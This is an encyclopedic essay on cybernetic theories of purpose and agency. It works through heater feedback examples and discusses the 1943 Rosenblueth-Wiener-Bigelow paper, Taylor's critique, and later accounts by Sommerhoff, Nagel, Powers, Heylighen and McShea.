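# Cybernetic accounts of agency and evolution as a learning process

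## Feedback, natural selection, learning and planning: the basic ideas

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines, as the American mathematician Norbert Wiener described it in his book *Cybernetics* (1948). He took the name from the Greek word for a helmsman, who watches the heading, moves the rudder, sees the effect and moves the rudder again. Cyberneticians found the same feedback loop in steam engines, in the regulation of blood sugar and in the movements of animals. They also used it to explain how a physical system can pursue a goal, beginning with a 1943 paper by Wiener and two colleagues that defined purpose in terms of feedback. On such accounts, an agent is roughly a system that acts to reach or maintain some state despite disturbances.

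A related tradition compares evolution to learning by trial and error. Organisms vary, some variants leave more descendants than others, and the lineage keeps the variations that worked. The psychologist Donald Campbell described both processes as blind variation and selective retention. If the likeness is more than a metaphor, a lineage can learn even when none of its members does.

### Negative feedback

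Åström and Murray (2008), in their control engineering textbook *Feedback Systems*, use "feedback" to describe two or more connected systems that influence each other. In a heated room, for example, the heater changes the temperature, and the temperature changes the heater's output through a thermometer and a controller.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Let T be the temperature of the room in degrees Celsius. The controller sets the heater to give 4 × (20 − T) units of heat, and the walls lose T minus the outside temperature. On a day when it is 5 degrees outside, the room settles where gain equals loss:

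4 × (20 − T) = T − 5, which gives T = 17.

At 17 degrees the heater gives 12 units and the walls lose 12.

Now the outside temperature drops to 0. At 17 degrees, the room loses 17 units of heat through its walls while the heater still gives 12, so the room cools and the heater's output rises. At 16.5 degrees the heater gives 14 units and the walls lose 16.5. At 16 degrees both are 16, and the room stops cooling. The outside temperature has fallen by five degrees, but the room has cooled by only one. If the heater's output had stayed at 12, the room would have cooled to 12 degrees before the heat loss fell to match it.

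The 20 in the formula is the reference value, the temperature the controller acts to maintain. The error is the reference value minus the sensed value, here 20 − T. The cold spell is a disturbance, an outside influence that pushes the variable away from its reference value. In negative feedback, the error produces action that shrinks the error. "Negative" refers only to the direction of that action, which opposes the change in temperature by supplying more heat when the temperature falls and less when it rises.

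The room never reaches 20 degrees because, as Åström and Murray explain, a controller whose output is proportional to the error needs some error to act. At 20 degrees the formula gives no heat, and an unheated room cannot stay at 20 when it is 5 outside. A stronger response narrows the gap but does not close it. With 9 in place of 4, the room settles at 18.5. Engineers close the gap by adding a term that accumulates the error over time, so the heating keeps rising as long as any error remains. The leftover error makes it harder to infer a system's goal from its behaviour. Someone who watched only where the temperature settled would guess that the goal was 17 on one day and 16 on the next, although the reference value is 20 on both.

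Control without feedback, which engineers call open-loop control, sets the action without measuring its result. The stuck heater is the crudest example. A better open-loop heater has a thermometer on the outside wall and gives one more unit of heat for every degree that the outside temperature falls. Åström and Murray call this feedforward. The controller measures the disturbance and counters it before it has any effect. In the room described above, feedforward would hold the temperature at exactly 17 degrees, which is better than with feedback. But suppose someone opens a window and the room loses heat twice as fast. The outdoor thermometer does not register the window, so the heater stays at 12 units and the room falls to 11 degrees. The feedback heater responds to the room's temperature, whatever has cooled it, so the room falls only to 15.

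| Conditions | Feedback | Feedforward | Heater stuck at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 degrees outside | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| 0 degrees outside | 16 | 17 | 12 |
| 5 degrees outside, window open | 15 | 11 | 11 |

Feedforward is only as good as the assumptions about the room that the designer built into it. Feedback works with much cruder assumptions, but it acts only after an error has occurred. If the correction arrives late, the variable may also overshoot and swing back and forth.

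In positive feedback, a deviation causes action that enlarges it. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker, the sound is amplified again and again until it becomes a howl. The same thing happens in the room if an electrician reverses the heater's rule to 4 × (T − 20). With 5 degrees outside, gain and loss now balance at 25 degrees, but this balance is unstable. At 26 degrees the heater gives 24 units and the walls lose only 21, so the room grows hotter still. At 24 degrees the heater gives 16 units and the walls lose 19, so the room cools further. Such growth usually stops when some component reaches its limit. Organisms use positive feedback where they need a very fast response.

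Bodies also contain many negative feedback loops. When blood glucose rises after a meal, the pancreas releases insulin and the liver stores the excess. When glucose runs low, the pancreas releases glucagon, which has the opposite effect. According to Åström and Murray, the two hormones together keep the concentration near 90 milligrams per 100 millilitres. Nobody chose this level, so the reference value, if there is one, must have come from somewhere else.

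### Attractors

A marble released anywhere on the inside of a bowl rolls back and forth, climbing a little less each time, until it comes to rest at the bottom. The bottom is an attractor, which is a state or set of states that a dynamical system (any system whose condition changes over time) moves towards from many starting points. The starting points that lead to an attractor make up its basin.

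The marble needs friction to come to rest. MathWorld's *Attractor*, an entry in an online mathematics encyclopedia, notes that systems which lose no energy have no attractors, and a marble without friction would roll from side to side for ever. An attractor can also be a repeating path instead of a single resting point. The pendulum of a spring-driven clock settles into the same regular swing from different starting positions, and the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen counts that path as an attractor in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Attractors*. A system may have several attractors. A bowl with a ridge across its floor has two low points, and where the marble stops depends on where it started.

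The heated room also has an attractor, at 17 degrees on the milder day and 16 on the colder one. The room with the stuck heater has one too. Each of these systems returns to its attractor after a small disturbance, whether or not it contains a thermometer, a reference value or anything that acts on an error. An observer who sees a system return to a state therefore learns very little about the mechanism that returns it.

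### Natural selection and fitness

Natural selection requires variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction. Take a field with 50 tall plants and 50 short ones. Suppose tall plants leave three offspring each on average and short plants one, offspring grow to their parent's height, and the parents then die. The next generation has 150 tall plants and 50 short ones, so the share of tall plants has risen from a half to three quarters. If height were not inherited, and half of every plant's offspring grew tall whatever the parent's height, the share would still be a half. It would also stay at a half if tall and short plants left equal numbers of offspring. If every plant had the same height, selection could not act on height.

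In *The Units of Selection*, the geneticist Lewontin (1970) stated these conditions in a form that biologists and philosophers still cite. He stressed how little they assume. Offspring may resemble their parents because of genes or culture, and resources need not be scarce. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use will still change in proportion if one divides faster than the other. Anything that varies, reproduces and passes on its differences may evolve in this way, and Lewontin applied the argument to molecules, cells and whole populations.

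Lewontin's wording requires fitness itself to be heritable, but the philosopher of biology Godfrey-Smith (2007) shows in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* that selection does not need this. If tall plants lose their advantage in the second generation, their offspring inherit their height but not their fitness, and the move from a half to three quarters still happens. Given the other conditions, offspring need only be more like their parents than like individuals picked at random from the parents' generation.

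Fitness is the expected number of offspring of a type in a given environment. Because it is an expected number, one individual's luck does not change it. If lightning kills a tall plant before it seeds, the fitness of tallness is no lower. The definition includes the environment because the same difference between types can matter a great deal in one environment and not at all in another. Lewontin reports test-tube experiments in which Spiegelman and his colleagues let RNA molecules copy themselves with the help of an enzyme. One mutant RNA resisted a chemical that interferes with copying. With the chemical present, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original type every 4.1, so the mutant multiplied about seventeenfold in the time the original took to multiply fourfold. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute.

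Counting offspring ignores how quickly organisms reproduce. Godfrey-Smith illustrates this with an imaginary population in which type A cells split in two every day and type B cells every second day. Every cell leaves two offspring, so the types have equal counts, but after four days a single A cell has become 16 cells and a single B cell has become 4. Counting offspring works for annual plants and other organisms whose generations are synchronised. For most others it is an idealisation, and biologists who need to account for timing compare rates of increase instead.

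### Learning

OpenStax's *Learning*, part of an introductory psychology textbook, defines learning as a relatively permanent change in behaviour or knowledge that results from experience, and contrasts it with reflexes and instincts, which are innate. This definition doesn't require the change to be an improvement. An animal that was once frightened in a harmless corner and has avoided it ever since has learned something, though it may be worse off. A comparison with natural selection needs a narrower definition, in which learning is change through experience that improves later performance. To apply it, one has to specify the measure of performance, such as food found or mistakes made.

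The heater in the earlier example does not learn, because after a hundred winters it responds to cold exactly as it did in the first. Suppose a second heater recorded the error and, after a week of chilly rooms, raised the multiplier from 4 to 9. The next time it was 5 degrees outside, the room would settle at 18.5 degrees instead of 17. By the narrower definition, this heater has learned a little, because earlier errors changed its rule and the room is now closer to its reference value.

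The field of plants is a harder case. In the first generation, the average plant left two offspring. If tall plants keep their advantage, the average in the second generation is two and a half. The population does better because of what happened to earlier plants, but no plant grew taller as a result of experience. If anything learned, it was the population, and it is reasonable to doubt that a population can have experience.

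### Reflex, habit and planning

An animal can arrive at an action in more than one way. Suppose a rat lives in a forked maze, with food down the left arm and water down the right.

A rat blinks when a puff of air reaches its eye. This is a reflex, which is a fixed, unlearned response to a stimulus. Some reflexes are also feedback loops. For example, bright light makes the pupil narrow, which reduces the light entering the eye.

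A rat has turned left at a fork in a maze and found food on fifty mornings, and on the fifty-first it turns left again. If past success has simply made turning left its response to the fork, and the rat doesn't consider what lies at the end of the arm, the turn is a habit, which is learned, unlike the blink reflex.

To plan is to use a model to predict the outcomes of several possible actions, compare them, and choose an action. Heylighen and Joslyn (2001), in *Cybernetics and Second-Order Cybernetics*, define a model as a representation of processes in the world that allows predictions. Many writers use the word more loosely, for any internal structure that lets a system respond as if it predicted what its surroundings will do. In this looser sense, even the feedforward heater has a model, because its rule reflects how fast the walls lose heat. But it does not plan, because it never compares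 possible actions. A rat that plans would predict that going left leads to food and going right leads to water, then choose according to what it needs.

When a rat is hungry and the food is on the left of the maze, it turns left whether it is planning or acting from habit. The difference shows when something changes, for example when the rat has eaten its fill before entering the maze and arrives thirsty. A rat that plans can turn right the first time this happens, if it has learned that the water is there. A rat that acts from habit keeps turning left until enough disappointing visits have weakened the habit.

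### Three questions

What makes a system an agent, if a marble in a bowl and a heated room both return to their earlier state after a disturbance? Does natural selection itself learn, or does it only produce organisms that learn? When does selection favour animals that plan, given that reflex and habit are quicker and often lead to the same action?

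## Purpose as behaviour steered by negative feedback

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, defined purpose in a way that could apply to both a cat and a torpedo. They counted behaviour as purposeful if an observer could interpret it as directed to a goal. They called purposeful behaviour "teleological", after teleology, the study of purposes, if negative feedback controlled it. Most later arguments about purpose in cybernetics, including those against this account, start from the 1943 paper.

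### The anti-aircraft predictor

The paper grew out of Wiener's wartime attempt, with the engineer Bigelow, to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device that would use tracking data to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. If the shell takes 20 seconds to climb and the aircraft flies at 100 metres a second, the gunners have to aim two kilometres ahead. The project was not a success, according to Pickering in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as action that reduces the gap between a present state and an intended one. For the gunners, this was the gap between the aircraft and the exploding shells.

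Wiener and Bigelow also noticed that a machine under feedback control can overshoot its target, correct too strongly in the other direction and miss by more each time. They asked Rosenblueth, a physiologist at Harvard, whether patients ever show anything similar. Wiener (1948) recalled in *Cybernetics* that Rosenblueth at once named purpose tremor, which often follows injury to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps coordinate movement. The patient has no obvious disturbance at rest, but when he or she tries to carry a glass of water from a table to the mouth, the hand swings back and forth, more widely the closer it gets, and the water spills.

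The likeness between the patient's oscillations and the machine's impressed all three men, and they proposed that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. Two systems can oscillate in the same way for different reasons, so the likeness was only a reason to look for feedback in the cerebellum, but it gave physiologists a hypothesis to test.

### The classification

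Rosenblueth and colleagues began by describing an object only by its input, meaning any outside event that modifies it, and its output, meaning any change it produces in its surroundings. They left its internal structure to what they called functional study. This allowed them to compare animals with machines, even though the two have little in common internally. It also led them to define behaviour very broadly, as any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings, and they then subdivided behaviour step by step.

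They first distinguished active from passive behaviour. In active behaviour the object supplies the energy for what it does, perhaps from a store it filled earlier. A thrown stone is passive, because all its energy comes from the throw. A soaring bird is passive too, because it only controls energy that stays in the moving air.

Rosenblueth and colleagues divided active behaviour into purposeful and random. Purposeful behaviour "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and a goal is a final condition in which the object "reaches a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. When a torpedo hits a ship, for example, the two are in the same place at the same time. They did not think all machines are purposeful. A clock is designed for a purpose, but its hands move without heading for any particular final condition. A gunner may use a gun for a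 purpose, but can also fire it at random. They argued that a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is different because its purpose is intrinsic to the way it performs.

Purposeful behaviour may or may not involve feedback. Feedback here means negative feedback, in which the object's remaining error relative to its goal controls what it does. The torpedo corrects its course as it goes, but a snake striking at a frog does not, because the strike is probably over before a signal from the eye could reach the muscles. Continuous feedback works better when the target moves, although it can also produce growing swings like those of the patient's hand.

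Some behaviour with feedback is predictive and some is not. An amoeba follows the source to which it reacts, with no sign that it anticipates where a moving source will go. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be. Prediction of this kind requires information about time and at least one dimension of space. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that a bloodhound on a trail does not predict, because smell gives it only spatial information.

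Rosenblueth and colleagues also ranked predictions by order. A cat chasing a mouse makes a first-order prediction, because it foresees only the path of the mouse. Someone throwing a stone at a moving target makes a second-order prediction, because they must foresee the path of the stone as well. Shooting with a sling or a bow requires a still higher order. Rosenblueth and colleagues guessed that the nervous system of a rat or a dog cannot manage the third or fourth order, and that this may be part of what separates humans from other mammals. However, the ranking is hard to apply by their own method, because a practised thrower may hit the target without foreseeing the path of the stone, and an observer who sees only the throw could not tell. Prediction of any order also differs from planning, which involves comparing several possible actions as well.

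They admitted that other classifications were possible, but preferred this one partly because it drew attention to prediction and partly because it applied in the same way to machines and living things.

### Purposeful behaviour without feedback

Rosenblueth and colleagues' classification includes purposeful behaviour without feedback, such as a snake's strike. This appears to contradict their statement that "all purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feed-back".

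In the doctoral thesis *Organisms as Agents*, Nahas (2025) suggests that Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow used the word "feedback" in two senses. They explained their claim that purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback by adding that some signal from the goal must direct the behaviour at some time. The snake meets this weaker condition because it sees the frog before it strikes. But a signal that arrives only at the start is not negative feedback as they had defined it, since no error controls the movement once it has begun. The strike is more like the feedforward heater, which measures the outdoor temperature but not the room's.

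Another of their examples fails even the weaker condition. They described a machine that someone sets to hit a luminous object, although the machine cannot detect light. Only the person who aimed it receives any signal from the goal. This makes the machine hard to distinguish from a gun, which they had just said has no purpose of its own.

The words "may be interpreted" are another difficulty, because a determined observer can interpret almost anything as directed to a goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues conceded that their definition was vague, even "operationally largely meaningless". They kept the concept of purpose because they thought voluntary action was a clear case of it. Someone who decides to drink from a glass chooses the purpose, and the muscle movements follow. Rosenblueth and colleagues regarded this purpose as a physiological fact that does not depend on anyone's interpretation.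 But it is a fact about what happens inside a person, which their method ignores.

The narrower class, teleological behaviour, is easier to defend because an experimenter can test for it by moving the target and seeing whether the object changes course. The torpedo will turn, unlike the snake in mid-strike.

### Causes that lie in the future

Scientists had long distrusted teleology because it seemed to require causes in the future. If a torpedo turns in order to hit a ship, the hit comes after the turn, and a later event cannot cause an earlier one. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter of *The Things We Do*, gives the usual cybernetic answer that present causes are enough as long as they act in a circle.

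Suppose a torpedo senses the sound of a ship 10 degrees to the right of its course, and its rudder moves to the right. A moment later the angle is 6 degrees and the rudder moves back a little, then the angle is 3 degrees, and so on. Each movement of the rudder depends on an angle the torpedo has already sensed, and changes the next angle. The collision happens after these movements, and does not cause them. The same is true of behaviour that involves prediction, as when a cat runs ahead of a mouse because of where it has already seen the mouse go.

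In *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, von Glasersfeld (1990) separates final causes from goal-directedness, both of which the word "teleology" had covered. A feedback loop can explain how a system pursues a goal without a final cause acting from the future.

Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote that purposefulness in their sense is "quite independent of causality, initial or final", and that causality concerns functional relationships while teleology concerns behaviour. Their meaning is unclear, and Nahas considers three readings. They may have had circular causation in mind, although that would not cover purposeful behaviour without feedback. They may have thought of purpose as a useful description that explains nothing causally. Or, as Nahas thinks most likely, they may have meant that causes belong to the study of an object's internal workings and purposes to the study of its behaviour,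 so that looking for backward causes confuses the two. None of these readings requires a cause in the future, but only circular causation explains why the torpedo turns.

Tugby, in *Teleology*, a 2024 introduction to the metaphysics of goals and functions, points out that explaining something by its purpose does not imply that the end ever comes about. A knife has the function of cutting even if it stays in a drawer forever. A cut that never happens cannot have caused anything, so the knife's function cannot depend on backward causation. The same point raises a difficulty for defining a goal by a relation to another object, as Rosenblueth and colleagues did.

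### The exchange with Taylor

In its October 1950 issue, Philosophy of Science, which had published the original paper, printed a critique by the philosopher Richard Taylor, a reply by Rosenblueth and Wiener, and Taylor's rejoinder.

Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, took the definitions literally. If behaviour is any change with respect to the surroundings, then a motionless object behaves whenever the things around it move. The definition of a goal is also too broad. It relies on the word "correlation", which Rosenblueth and colleagues never explained, so Taylor gave it its ordinary meaning of some mutual relationship, which almost any two things have.

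A clock's behaviour is active because its spring supplies its energy. If the clock runs down at ten past four, just as a train leaves the station, it reaches a final condition that coincides with another event. The definition's wording then allows an observer to say that the clock's purpose was to stop when the train left. Rosenblueth and colleagues had excluded clocks because there is no final condition for which their movement "strives", but striving is what the definition was supposed to explain.

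Rosenblueth and Wiener, a little exasperated, reply in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* that Taylor seems to object to nearly everything in the earlier paper, including its definition of behaviour and its use of "correlation". They also revised the classification. According to Nahas, they now accepted that passive behaviour can be purposeful and gave the examples of a compass needle and a weighted roulette wheel. This removes the oddity that the soaring bird had no purpose under the old scheme, however carefully it steered. But it also broadens a definition that Taylor had already criticised as too broad. A compass needle swings to the north from any starting angle, much as a marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl.

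Taylor's argument works against "purposeful" behaviour in the broad sense, but much less well against the narrower class of behaviour under negative feedback. If the train had left ten minutes late, the clock would still have stopped at ten past four, so the clock was not controlled by any error relative to the train.

Taylor also thought the definition left out what people mean by purpose. People do not have to watch their own behaviour to find out what they are trying to do, as they would if a purpose were only a pattern in behaviour. He doubted that anyone could say what the goal of an inanimate object is without tacitly relying on human purposes. For example, a torpedo's run ends in an explosion, metal fragments and a hole in a ship, and people choose the hole as the goal because they know what navies want.

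Rosenblueth and Wiener answered with the example of a car that follows a man along a road to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour if a mechanism with artificial sense organs steered it instead of a human. It makes very little difference to the man, who has to dodge in the same way. But another driver might follow the man to return a dropped wallet, and for most of the way this car would move exactly like the first. The two drivers have different purposes from the start, although an observer would have to wait to learn which is which.

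They also criticised Taylor for not saying what he meant by purpose. In his rejoinder he conceded this but denied that the omission had weakened his objections. He proposed that behaviour is purposeful when the agent desires something and acts in a way that it believes will bring it about. He used "belief" broadly enough to say that a man whose chair collapses under him had believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it. Taylor added that the cybernetic thesis was not new. The philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had reviewed an almost identical thesis in 1917, with a thermostat and a steam-engine governor among his examples.

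On Taylor's account, the two drivers differ because they want different things, and someone can have a purpose that nothing in the world will ever satisfy. But an amoeba or a torpedo has a purpose only if it has desires and beliefs, and he uses "belief" so broadly that it is hard to say which things have beliefs.

### Missing goals and multiple goals

In 1959 the philosopher Israel Scheffler raised two problems about goals for the cybernetic definition. One is that a goal may not exist. On the 1943 definition, an object with a goal is heading for some relation to another object, and under feedback control it receives signals from that object along the way. If the other object does not exist, the first can neither be related to it nor receive signals from it. Yet when a prospector spends years digging for gold in a hill that contains none, the digging clearly has a purpose.

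Suppose a crew fires a sound-seeking torpedo with no ship in range. Its depth control is still teleological, because it can use water pressure to compare the torpedo's depth with the set depth. Its target-seeking mechanism has no error to correct, so by the definition that mechanism's behaviour is not teleological, although it would be if a ship were passing. A defender of the definition could accept this, because without a ship the torpedo has no target, only the capacity to follow one.

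That answer is less convincing for a cat sitting at a mousehole that the last mouse left yesterday. No mouse is sending the cat signals, and nothing the cat does brings it closer to one. It hardly moves, so an observer has little behaviour to interpret. Still, anyone who knows cats would say it is waiting for a mouse. Calling the hole the goal does not help, because the cat has already reached it and would have nothing left to wait for. A better suggestion is that the cat has a purpose because of what it would do if a mouse came out. But it might also pounce on a ball of wool, even though it is not waiting for one.

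Scheffler's other objection to the definition is that the same behaviour may fit several goals. A cat that catches a mouse under a dresser reaches the mouse, the dresser and a patch of floor at the same moment. All three outcomes are final conditions that relate the cat to another object, so the definition gives no reason to treat the mouse as the goal.

Feedback helps identify a goal if an experimenter can change the conditions. The cat would have gone to the door if the mouse had run there, so it was not after the dresser. But this method cannot separate goals that always occur together. The cat could be pursuing the mouse as a meal, as a small warm body or as something that moves quickly. The goal of the cat at the empty hole is even harder to identify, since sitting still is equally consistent with waiting for a mouse, a saucer of cream or the end of the rain.

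### Goals as stored reference values

Looking inside the system makes some of these problems easier. In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (1978), the control theorist William Powers argued that psychology had failed to describe control from the behaving system's point of view and had misidentified the signals in the control loop. If a controller compares what it senses with an internal reference value, one can take that value as its goal. The value already exists in the controller, even if the world never comes to match it.

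The heated room in the earlier example settled below its reference value, so identifying the goal with the final condition, as Rosenblueth and colleagues did, gets the room's goal wrong. If the goal is instead the stored value, a system can have a goal it cannot reach. A thermostat set to 30 still has 30 as its goal, even if the heater can never warm the room above 25. Similarly, the torpedo in the empty sea is still set to keep the sound straight ahead, although there is no sound.

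Where several goals fit the behaviour, an engineer can open the device and find out which variable it compares with which value. This settles some disputes, but the goal found this way may not be the one the builders had in mind. Suppose a torpedo steers so that its left and right microphones pick up equally loud sound, and the target ship tows a noise-maker on a long cable. The torpedo turns towards the noise-maker and blows it up. The navy wanted to sink the ship, but the steering still worked correctly, because it was set to reduce the difference in loudness between the microphones.

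A reference value can replace the desire in Taylor's account, but not the belief. Suppose the cat's brain stores a reference value that only a caught mouse would satisfy. This would explain what the cat is after, but not why it is sitting at this hole when there is a mouse behind the stove. To explain that, one has to add that the cat wrongly believes there is a mouse in the hole.

In 1943, Rosenblueth and colleagues wanted to recognise purpose from behaviour alone, without considering the internal workings of cats or torpedoes. If the stored value determines the goal, their method also has a problem, because the internal workings then matter a good deal and two cars that move identically may have different goals.

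Taylor's suspicion about human purposes also remains. A householder chose the thermostat's setting, and an engineer chose the torpedo's. The reference value identifies the state that a controller acts to maintain, but not whose goal that state is. Nahas argues that artefacts get their purposes from the people who make or use them, so an account of purpose modelled on artefacts leaves out the agent. Rosenblueth and colleagues called the torpedo "intrinsically purposeful" because of how it performs, but they gave no test to distinguish a goal of its own from one its designers gave it. Later definitions of goal-directedness differ on whether such a test is needed.

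## What separates a goal from a resting point, and an agent from a controller

A marble returns to the bottom of its bowl after a push, and a heated room returns to 17 degrees after someone briefly opens a window. Most people would say the heater has a goal and the marble does not. Many would add that the heater's goal belongs to the householder, whereas a cat's goals are its own. Someone can accept the first judgement and reject the second, so goal-directedness and agency need separate definitions.

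### Matching the response to the circumstances

In *Analytical Biology* (1950), Gerd Sommerhoff treated goal-directed behaviour as a match between what a system does and what is going on around it. He called the match directive correlation. Suppose an earlier condition C affects both the system's response R and the circumstances E that the response has to meet, and G is the result. R and E are directively correlated with respect to G if, for any two different values c and c′ within some range of C,

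R(c) with E(c) leads to G, but R(c) with E(c′) does not.

In words, the response suits the circumstances that arise, and it would have been the wrong response to the others.

The feedforward heater, which measures only the outside temperature, fits Sommerhoff's definition. When it is 5 degrees outside, a room at 17 degrees loses 12 units of heat and the heater supplies 12. When it is 0 degrees outside, the room loses 17 units and the heater supplies 17. If the two responses were swapped, the room would drift to 12 degrees on the cold day and 22 on the mild one. The snake's strike also fits, because the frog's position determines both where the snake strikes and where the frog is when the strike lands. The definition therefore covers goal-directed behaviour without feedback, which was a problem for the 1943 classification. It also excludes Taylor's clock, because the clock's stopping had no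 connection with the train's departure.

Whether it excludes the marble is less clear. When the marble is on the left side of the bowl, gravity pulls it to the right, and when the marble is on the right side, gravity pulls it to the left. Both combinations of position and pull lead to the bottom, while a marble on the left that was pulled to the left would never get there.

The philosopher Ernest Nagel, who built on Sommerhoff's work, associated goal-directedness with persistence and plasticity. Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, define persistence as the tendency to return to a path after a disturbance, and plasticity as the tendency to find that path from different starting points. The marble has both tendencies. Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, read Nagel as counting every process that restores an equilibrium as goal-directed, which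 he would have to do if persistence and plasticity were his only criteria.

However, Nagel also required the controlling variables to be independent. If x and y are the variables that together keep the system on course, any value of x must be compatible with any value of y at the same moment, within the system's working range. His example was the water content of the blood, which depends on both the kidneys and the muscles. The state of the muscles alone does not determine what the kidneys are doing. The marble fails this requirement because its position determines the pull on it.

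The independence requirement is hard to apply. While the heater is working, the room's temperature determines its output just as strictly as the marble's position determines the pull on it. To call temperature and output independent, one has to imagine the heater without its controller, and a critic may ask why one can't also imagine the marble without its bowl. The best reply is that the controller is a separate part. If someone cuts its wire, the room and the heater remain, and only the link between them is lost. But this makes goal-directedness depend on how an observer divides a system into parts.

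### States that take work to maintain

Cyberneticists can also exclude the marble by asking what happens when the energy runs out. In *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, Heylighen interprets a goal as an attractor far from equilibrium. To formalize this, let a system's state x change at a rate f(x, e), where e is its supply of energy. A set of states A is a goal if A is an attractor while the supply lasts and stops being one when e falls to zero. Without power, the room cools to the outside temperature, whereas the marble stays at the bottom of its bowl without any supply.

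This criterion also includes systems in which nothing responds to an error. The heater stuck at 12 units needs power to hold the room at 17 degrees when it is 5 outside. If someone opens a window for ten minutes, the room cools and then returns to 17. A candle flame leans over in a draught and straightens up again. The room at 17 degrees and the upright flame are both attractors far from equilibrium.

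Heylighen accepts that goal-directed systems can be very simple. He argues that resilient attractors tend to form by themselves in complex networks of chemical reactions, and that these networks are a model of the first goal-directed systems. *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* (Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen, 2021) develops the idea with a mathematical theory of the conditions under which reaction networks maintain themselves. No part of such a network needs to store a reference value.

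Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness* has a stricter version, in which the system must actively intervene to reach and keep its goal. The stuck heater does not intervene, since it supplies 12 units of energy whatever happens. Only a lasting disturbance, such as a long cold spell, will reveal this.

A goal in this sense may be a range of states. Ashby, one of the founders of cybernetics, used the term "essential variables" for the quantities that must stay within limits for an organism to survive. Human body temperature, for instance, has to stay between roughly 35 and 40 °C. Unlike a reference value, an essential variable matters even if nothing in the body senses it. Breathing responds mainly to carbon dioxide, so a swimmer who hyperventilates before a dive can faint from lack of oxygen before feeling much urge to breathe, even though the system that controls breathing is working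 normally. Ashby called systems "ultrastable" if they change their own feedback rules when their essential variables leave these limits.

### Testing for a controlled variable

Powers devised a test to find out what a system is controlling. Richard Marken's foreword to Powers's *Living Control Systems* explains that an observer needs such a test because a living system produces many results but controls only some of them. The controlled results stay consistent because the system keeps varying its actions to cancel disturbances. Psychologists had often dismissed this variation as noise.

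The experimenter first guesses which quantity the system controls, then works out how far a disturbance would move that quantity if the system did nothing. If the observed change is much smaller than the predicted one, something may be opposing the disturbance. The experimenter then checks that the opposition comes from the system's own action and that it stops when the system can no longer sense the quantity.

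When the outside temperature drops from 5 degrees to 0, P is five degrees for the feedback heater and O is only one. The experimenter then seals the thermometer in a jar at 17 degrees and repeats the cold spell. The heater's output stays at 12 and the room cools by the full five degrees, so the heater had been controlling something that the thermometer sensed.

One disturbance is not enough, because the feedforward heater cancels the cold spell completely but does nothing about an open window. For the window, O equals P.

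The test can also correct a plausible guess about which variable a system controls. Suppose the experimenter holds a small candle under the feedback heater's thermometer, making it read three degrees above the rest of the room. If the heater did not adjust its output, the reading would rise from 17 to 20. Instead, the heater cuts its output until the thermometer reads 17.6 and the room is at 14.6. The room has cooled by 2.4 degrees, while the reading has risen by only 0.6. The heater therefore controls the temperature at the thermometer, and controls the room's temperature only to the extent that the two agree. Marken makes the same point about organisms, which in Powers's theory control what they perceive.

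If the experimenter tilts the marble's bowl, the marble moves to a new lowest point. Anyone who knows the bowl's shape and the strength of gravity can predict exactly where it will go, so there is no opposition to the tilt left to explain. The marble has no output for the experimenter to hold fixed and no senses to block. This is similar to Nagel's distinction, but here the experimenter tests the link between the parts by breaking it.

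Powers's test finds the variable that a system controls, and repeated disturbances show roughly the value at which the system keeps it. The test works equally well on a thermostat and a cat, but it does not show whether either has a goal of its own.

### Guidance from a larger field

The biologist Daniel McShea thinks most accounts misplace the source of goal-directedness, which he and Babcock locate in a larger field that surrounds and guides an entity. In their theory, a system is goal-directed if the field directs the entity to its path from different starting points (plasticity) and back to that path after disturbances (persistence). For example, a sunflower turns with the light, and chemical gradients much larger than a cell keep the cell on course in an embryo.

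The main example is the dung beetle, which rolls its ball away from the dung pile in a straight line, over stones and through grass, so that other beetles don't steal it. A map built into its brain would fail as soon as the ground differed from it, and a fixed sequence of steps would fail at the first stumble. The beetle instead steers by polarised light from the sky. When experimenters fitted beetles with small shields that hid the sky, the beetles could no longer find their way from the pile.

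This experiment shows that the beetle needs the light, but not that the light supplies the goal. The same sky would guide a beetle walking north, south or back to the pile. Babcock and McShea concede that to know whether a given entity will be goal-directed in a field, one must know its internal mechanisms as well as the field. It seems fairer to say that the field lets the beetle recover from errors, while the beetle's nervous system determines what counts as an error.

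Because Babcock and McShea do not require Nagel's independence, they accept that a rock falling down a well is goal-directed, though only minimally. The marble should count too. They distinguish organisms from rocks by agency, which depends on where the guiding fields are. When a rip current carries a swimmer away from shore, the current directs the movement. Another swimmer leaves the shore to escape noisy children. The sound comes from outside, but the swimmer's wish for quiet directs the muscles. Babcock and McShea suggest that this wish may be a large-scale pattern of neural activity with the motor centres nested inside it. The second swimmer acts as an agent because the guiding field and the guided parts both belong to the swimmer.

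Agency then comes in degrees. An *Escherichia coli* bacterium swimming towards food has a little, because it controls its flagellum, and a rock, which controls no part of itself, has none. But a torpedo controls its rudder, so it is not obvious why the torpedo should have less agency than the bacterium. The bacterium might have more if we count nested levels, though a more elaborate torpedo could narrow the gap.

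### Systems that maintain themselves

Heylighen and Joslyn distinguish the torpedo from the bacterium by where their goals come from. Designers give artificial systems their main goals, whereas an organism's main goal is its own survival. *The Origins of Goal-Directedness*, from the Brussels research centre CLEA, likewise describes survival as the primary goal and keeping a room warm as one of many subordinate goals.

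However, the origin of a goal is a weak reason to treat the two differently. Heylighen and Joslyn say that natural selection built the goal of survival into organisms, so the bacterium's goal also came from outside. Beni and Friston report an argument that a heat-seeking missile's purposiveness is intrinsic because it does not depend on what its designer consciously intended.

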